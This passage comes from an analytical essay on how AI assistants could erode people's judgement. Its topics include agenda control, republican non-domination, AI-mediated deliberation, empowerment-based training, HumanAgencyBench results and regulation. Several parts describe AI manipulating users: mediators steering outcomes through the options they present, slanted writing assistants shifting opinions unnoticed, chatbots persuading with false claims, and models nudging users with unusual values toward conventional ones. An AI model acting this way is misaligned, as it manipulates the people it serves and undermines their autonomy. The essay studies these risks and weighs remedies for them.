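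Controlling the agenda gives less power when one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. If Carlos preferred the library to the clinic, the library would beat either rival, and the system could stop it only by leaving it off the list. Councillors who already had a library in mind might object. Boudreaux worries about options nobody has in mind, because those an AI system excludes are "just not there anymore". Letting any councillor add an option would help when someone has the missing option in mind, but would do little when nobody does.

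Human officials have long used this power. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed budget proposals that voters can only accept or reject, like those made by school boards in Oregon. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend 10,000 dollars per pupil, and rejecting the proposal would cut spending to 6,000. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she will accept anything below 14,000, so a board that wants high spending can get almost that much. If rejection meant spending nothing, the board could get almost 20,000.

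By the same reasoning, dependence strengthens agenda control. If people in a town have forgotten how to run its services, rejecting an AI system's proposal would leave them with a terrible alternative, so their council could accept nearly anything while keeping the right to refuse.

### Depending on a kind provider

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that people could be unfree even if the systems propose good options and their owners are generous. In *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), he defines freedom as non-domination. A dominates B if A has the power to interfere in B's choices and B cannot control how A uses that power. His standard case is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him, so he has reason to keep the master in a good mood. On this view, Walter, the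 contented servant, is unfree if he cannot check his master's power, however considerate the master is.

If a few companies owned the machines that produce everyone's food and medicine, and could cut off any person or town at will, everybody would live by their permission, even if the companies never cut anyone off. People who knew this would probably be careful about what they said in public. Pettit's informal test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. More abundance would not help people pass this test, because those who receive more from the same owners also have more to lose by offending them.

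Whether the AI systems themselves could dominate people depends on whether they are agents, since for Pettit only agents can dominate. A drought limits people's choices without dominating them, and a system that only carries out orders is an instrument of whoever gives them. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit argue that companies and states, as well as human beings, can be agents with aims of their own. An AI system that had its own aims, controlled what people needed and was accountable to nobody could presumably dominate people too, including its owners.

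The philosopher Matthew Kramer doubts that unused power makes anyone unfree. He imagines a giant who could easily rule a village but has no wish to. If the giant is almost certain never to interfere, Kramer sees no reason to call the villagers unfree. This objection suits well-designed AI, because engineers might make a machine's good behaviour more reliable than any person's. But somebody can retrain a machine, just as the giant's character can change, and the villagers would then have no remedy. They have good reason to want one, even if Kramer is right about the word "freedom".

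People can depend on a provider without being dominated by it if they control it. Pettit describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him the key that evening, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set and can change. Similarly, people who depend completely on a public water supply are not dominated by its engineers, because they can complain, sue, or vote out the officials responsible.

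The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* similarly argues that, in public life, identifiable humans must have authority over decisions that involve AI, and that these decisions must be transparent enough for people to contest. It adds that schools and universities must teach people to use AI without surrendering their own judgement. If these conditions are met, machines could supply nearly everything without dominating anyone.

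The reply depends on the controls working when people use them. A court order protects someone only if officials carry it out, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a reason to fear that officials would stop doing so once they no longer needed that person. A legal right to a share of what the machines produce is much better than a gift, but it also depends on officials enforcing it. The republican argument shows what people would have to secure, and the prospect of losing leverage is a reason to secure it while governments still need them.

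### AI that helps people decide together

AI could also improve collective decisions. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, every landmark in computing since the first digital machines has renewed the debate over whether computers do more for democratic communication or for coercion. Experiments now provide some evidence for the hopeful view.

AI systems can inform voters. "Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search" (Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their choice shortly before the 2024 election. In its experiments, researching political topics with a chatbot improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had Americans talk to a chatbot that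 responded to their particular evidence for a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But chatbots can also mislead people by quickly producing relevant claims that are false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

AI can also help people find agreement. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group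 the most successful statements. Members ranked and criticised them, and the system wrote new versions.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the views of group members moved closer together. The revised statements also took account of the minority's criticisms, so they did not simply report the majority view. However, the AI's advantage was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Agreement is also a limited measure of success, because a group can agree on something foolish, and these groups did not have to live with the results.

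A mediator that writes the proposals partly controls the agenda. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) formally models a process with a single mediator. In the simplest version, people vote for any proposal closer to their ideal than the status quo, much like the voters facing Oregon's school boards. Several different compromises could often win such a vote, and the mediator determines which ones people consider. The Habermas Machine reduces this power by showing people more than one statement and revising the statements in response to criticism. Letting participants submit their own statements or consult a rival mediator would reduce it further.

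Participants in the study by Tessler and colleagues began by writing their own opinions. If their assistants had written the opinions, the mediator would have been finding common ground among the assistants' texts, and the participants might have learned less about the issues. Political knowledge may be especially vulnerable to the kind of collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues model, because one vote rarely changes a result and most people already have little practical reason to study the issues.

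## Ways to delegate and keep judgement

People using the Habermas Machine write down their own opinions before it drafts anything, so they do some of the thinking themselves. Designers could divide the work between people and personal assistants in a similar way. Other proposals are to have assistants ask questions, train them to keep people's options open, or ban some kinds of influence. Most of these would weaken only one or two of the five premises, and researchers have tested hardly any of them on choices about how to live.

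### Giving the person a separate task

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, discuss people who use AI advice in a particular field, such as medicine or driving. In their view, much of the trouble comes from giving a person and a system the same task and leaving the person to correct the system's mistakes. The mistakes are rare and hard to spot, so the person's attention wanders and she gets little practice. They cite research in which drivers of automated cars reacted more slowly the more they trusted the car. In another study, consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports.

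One way to delegate and keep judgement is to give people a task of their own. Some driver-assistance systems push back gently through the pedal and steering wheel but leave the driving to the driver, and people who use them do not react more slowly. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system each checked for cancer independently. Together they detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists and saved a lot of work. The radiologist still examines every scan, so she should keep her skill, but the study did not measure this.

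Nadia, the pharmacist with a year's leave, could copy the radiologist by writing down what she would do with the year, and why, before she sees her assistant's recommendation. She would get practice at choosing either way, and any difference between the two answers would give her something to think about. This would weaken the first half of premise 3, that people lose judgement about ends, even if the assistant does choose better. It would also use up most of the time that delegation saves, so it makes sense for a few large choices a year but not for small ones such as booking train tickets.

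A separate task is of little use if other people punish anyone who departs from the system's advice. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids is addicted. Doctors are still entitled to decide for themselves, but many will not dare to, because those who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences.

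### Warnings, practice and friction

Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to warn people when advice may be wrong. For example, a system could flag a case unlike those in its training data. NarxCare counts painkillers that people have bought for their pets, so it should alert doctors when a prescription came from a vet. Such warnings would weaken the claim in premise 5 that the loss is hard to notice. They could alert Nadia if her assistant got worse. But Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking.

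Warnings about aims are harder to design, because no test shows that a year of botany was the wrong choice. An assistant could still point out when Nadia's behaviour no longer fits the values it has been working from. If it has recorded that she loves learning and she has skipped three lectures, either the record is out of date or she is having a bad month, and she might know which even though the assistant can't tell.

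When people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people regularly practise without the system, as pilots already do. They do not think every skill needs this, since a programmer who can no longer write code alone may produce better programs with AI than she did without it. They know of no studies on whether practice prevents the loss of skill that AI causes. To practise judgement about aims, people might spend a month each year without an assistant's advice on them. They would also find out whether they could take these choices back from the assistant. RAND wants organisations to make a similar check that people could resume control.

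Their last proposal is "positive friction", a deliberate obstacle, such as a pause or a question, that makes people notice what they are doing. It addresses the second half of premise 3, that AI systems come to form people's wants. When Jakesch and colleagues had participants use a slanted writing assistant, only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it matched their own opinion, and only 30 per cent when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people cannot decide whether a change in their values suits them unless they can notice it. This is right, but awareness may not be enough, since the default in Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment still influenced people's choices after the researchers disclosed it.

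They would also like systems to adapt to each user's values, so that a user in Nairobi does not drift towards the values of a company in California. This might work against friction, because a system that closely fits a user's values could keep them from changing, as with Ines.

### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people without AI may be overwhelmed by the number and difficulty of their choices and become ineffective, but that people who use it may live by what he calls "autocomplete for life". To resolve this dilemma, he proposes an assistant modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have faced the main questions on a topic but does not try to convert them to her own view.

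Koralus argues that when people revise a view by answering somebody else's question, the new view is their own because they answered the question themselves. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor describes a man who looks at a watch that stopped at twelve, believes that it is noon, and happens to be right. The tutor then asks whether the man knows the time. Most students conclude that he does not, and they revise their view of knowledge.

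Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever relevant questions she considered. In a hurry, he might order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice if he thought about it for an hour. If the delivery app has a large banner showing what is most popular today, he may order that for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject on reflection. Only the first choice is in equilibrium, although he thought equally little about both.

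The proposal is less exhausting than it sounds, because people do not have to ask every question, only respond to the relevant ones when they come up. Someone enjoying dinner with friends does not need to wonder whether a better one exists elsewhere. A good assistant would therefore leave most decisions alone and ask Nadia one or two questions about botany, such as whether she would still want to do it if nobody ever heard about it.

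If the assistant worked, people would practise judging ends while using it, so premise 3 would be much weaker. Koralus reports no trial of such an assistant. The closest supporting evidence is that the Turkish pupils whose chatbot gave hints avoided the harm to learning that the ordinary chatbot caused. This is limited support for an assistant that helps people judge ends, because maths problems have right answers and the pupils only avoided harm.

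Another danger is that whoever picks the questions steers the answer. If the assistant asks Nadia about her pension but never about her friends, she will probably go back to the pharmacy. Koralus recognises that manipulators can ask questions too, and that a tutor's own opinions affect which questions she asks. He would let users own their assistants and choose between sets of questions developed by different communities. That would give more people the power to steer answers, but users need to know something about a subject to tell a good set of questions from a bad one.

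### Training assistants to keep options open

Another approach is to train AI systems to increase people's "empowerment", which has a precise meaning here. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. If A is her action and S′ the later state of the world,

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H measures uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before he knows her action, and H(S′ | A) is his uncertainty afterwards. If her actions make no difference, the two are equal and her empowerment is zero. If each of n actions reliably leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is log₂ n.

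This approach is appealing because a system can help people without knowing what they want. *AvE* (2020) describes the system as making it easier for a person to reach her goal herself, rather than reaching it for her. Training an assistant this way would discourage it from closing off her options, including the option of doing without it.

Suppose Nadia can enrol on one of several courses.

| Situation | Outcomes she can bring about | Empowerment |
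|---|---|---|
| The assistant enrols her on the best course whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
| It leaves four courses open | 4 | 2 bits |
| It finds four more | 8 | 3 bits |
| It leaves four open, and she has lost the ability to judge between them | 4 | 2 bits |
| It replaces the four with four she would hate | 4 | 2 bits |

The measure protects her from the first situation. But it gives the same score in the second, fourth and fifth because, like Van Parijs's real freedom, it counts what she could bring about and not how well she could choose. Training for empowerment could therefore keep the alternatives available, which would weaken the claim that delegation is hard to reverse, but it does nothing about the loss of judgement.

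Measuring what people actually do instead of what they could do does not solve the problem. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", the information that a person's actions carry about the future. If Nadia always chooses botany, for excellent reasons, an observer learns nothing from seeing her do it, so she scores zero, whereas she would score two bits if she chose by rolling a four-sided die.

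*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that maximising empowerment can favour useless options. In the paper's example, a person has three steps in which to act and might have any of four goals. One assistant lets her reach whichever goal she has. A second assistant blocks all four but gives her seven switches that do nothing she cares about. With the switches, she has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the first assistant, she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would give her the switches.

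Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this with a measure of whether she could reach each goal if she tried. The switches score zero on it. This second measure is clearly better, but somebody has to list the possible goals, and it still does not measure whether she can decide which to pursue. They do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective on its own.

A practical version has had some success with programmers. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code was. They trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the next step became hard to guess, leaving the decision to the programmer. In a test with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to a strong conventional assistant. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later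 deleted less of what they had accepted.

This is encouraging, because these users liked a system that left decisions to them. But there were only 18 of them, and programmers usually know what they want a program to do. Predictability is also a poor guide to which personal choices matter. If everyone in a man's family is a lawyer, his decision to go to law school may be easy to predict, but it may also be the one he most needs to think about.

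Helping one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) trained assistants in simulations to increase a user's empowerment and found that this could reduce a bystander's, even in simple settings. If Nadia's assistant reserves a place on each of the four courses to keep her options open, three other people may miss out.

### How existing assistants behave

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's agency and tested 25 language models on them. For each behaviour, they had a model write 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model marked the replies, starting each reply at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

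| Behaviour | What the test involves | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | The user leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | The user holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | The user includes one false claim among many true ones | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | The user asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
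| Encouraging learning | The user wants help to work out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | The user proposes that the model become, for example, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The test on major life decisions is the most relevant to premise 2. Models typically hesitated but still recommended something. Anthropic's models scored 59.5 per cent on average, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent, because they tended to steer users with unusual values towards the conventional benefit.

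Four of the newest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, whereas 12 older ones had scored below 10. But on maintaining social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent and its Claude 4 models between 12 and 24. More capable models do not automatically support agency better, and a developer's newer models can lose a behaviour that its older ones had. The newest models in the study date from the summer of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

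Marking this kind of behaviour is also partly a matter of opinion. When 468 people rated some of the replies, their ratings agreed with one another less than the marking model's ratings agreed with their average. Each test is a single message, so a high score does not show that a model's users keep their judgement over a year. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target, and suggest randomised trials to find out how the behaviours affect people.

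### Rules that developers set for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to a user who has said she wants to improve her skills. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This standard is close to Colburn's test for covert influence.

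OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from steering users towards an agenda through manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. A revision in October 2025 added that the models should support people's ties with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

If models followed these rules, the second half of premise 3 would be much less worrying. They would help less with the first half, because endorsement on reflection depends on the ability that is supposed to be fading. Ines would probably endorse her reliance on her assistant, but after 35 years of it, her endorsement might not mean much. A company can also rewrite its rules, and neither document shows how a model behaves in practice.

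### Laws and what companies disclose

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique considerably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It covers techniques that have this effect as well as those intended to have it. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

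These penalties are serious, but they apply to systems that the five premises exclude, not to one that openly serves its user while she gradually stops deciding anything.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, deal more directly with dependence. In its December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed that providers must not aim to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted. Providers would also have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not use "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Under these provisions, a regulator could object to dependence before it caused financial loss or injury. But the draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so it would hardly affect an assistant that ran someone's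 life in an impersonal, unemotional tone.

Few large companies have publicly acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk of AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for references to the 24 risks in their earlier survey of experts. Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI, but only four acknowledged loss of human agency, all of them in the information sector. An estimated 0.4 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged it. Even in the sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to this risk, only a tenth of the top 100 companies mentioned it.

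The study measured what companies acknowledge in public, so some may be doing more than they say and others less. It also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they seldom said which risk it was for, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these measures protects people's agency.

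### Whether people may decline to decide

Suppose Nadia has thought about it and would still rather let the assistant choose, because big decisions make her miserable. An assistant that insists on asking her questions is being paternalistic, since it overrules her for her own good. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users, such as experienced ones who know their request is vague but want a quick answer anyway, may reasonably prefer assistants with lower scores. The objection is strong because a person who values control over her own decisions should also value being able to delegate one.

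The objection is strongest against compulsion. An assistant could ask questions by default when a choice concerns aims, answer directly when it concerns means, and let any adult quickly change either setting, so nobody would have to make a decision they did not want to make. These defaults would still be a nudge, and on Enoch's account nudges slightly reduce autonomy even when they help. But an assistant that decides by default also nudges people, towards delegating their choices.

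The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that some such influence is inevitable, because every choice has to be presented in some form. Koralus thinks this argument is not enough, because that form may be unplanned, like the layout of an old city, and people who deliberately arrange choices have to justify what they do. He accepts that people need some defaults because they cannot consider every choice, but he would judge a default partly by whether it leaves them able to adapt. Workers with guaranteed pensions, for example, seldom had to think about saving, which probably left them less prepared when reforms required them to plan. By that standard, asking about aims is the better default.

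A second reply is to let people delegate whatever they like, but only for a limited time. Nadia's assistant could choose her aims for a year and then stop unless she renewed the arrangement. But she would click "renew" without reading, as people do with software terms. It would help if the assistant first showed her three decisions it had made that year, without its reasons, and asked what she would have done. This would take her an evening, which is little to ask given how much power she is delegating, and would give her some evidence about whether she could still choose for herself.

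People can also set limits in advance. At twenty-five, Ines could instruct her assistant never to choose her career or her partner, even if she later begged it to. Since the rule is hers, no company is treating her like a child. But at forty she may have good reasons to want something else, and the rule would then let her younger, less experienced self overrule her. A notice period could be a compromise. In Pettit's example, a man gives up the key to his drinks cupboard and can get it back only at a day's notice. If Ines could cancel her rule at a month's notice, it would protect her from decisions made in a bad week without binding her to the opinions she held at twenty-five.

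The objection is much weaker for children. Parents and schools already make them practise choosing, and a child who has never made her own choices lacks the experience to judge whether she needs to make them.

### When users prefer a system that decides

Any of these designs could fail in a competitive market. Koralus asks who would buy an assistant that confronts them with warnings they dislike if they had an alternative. Users' ratings of Claude suggest that many people enjoy being told what to do, and a company whose assistant asks questions may lose them to one whose assistant gives verdicts.

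However, the evidence on what users want is mixed. Programmers in the study by Ellis and colleagues preferred an assistant that stopped at decision points, and participants in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues gave up money to keep control. People may want to keep the decisions they feel competent to make and delegate the ones that frighten them. If so, market demand would help preserve their judgement about code more than their judgement about whether to leave a marriage.

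Users also compete with one another. A job applicant whose rivals let AI assistants plan their careers may feel she would fall behind with a slower assistant, even if she and her rivals would all rather decide for themselves. Abundance would weaken this pressure where people compete for income, but not where they compete for status or for a particular partner.

A legal requirement could stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. Governments could, for example, require every assistant's authority over its user's aims to expire after a year unless the user renews it. People could still delegate, and the rule would cost companies little, but nobody yet knows whether it would preserve anyone's judgement. To find out, researchers could give one group assistants whose authority expires and another group assistants whose authority doesn't, then take the assistants away after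 a year or two and compare how people in each group handle a decision that matters to them.
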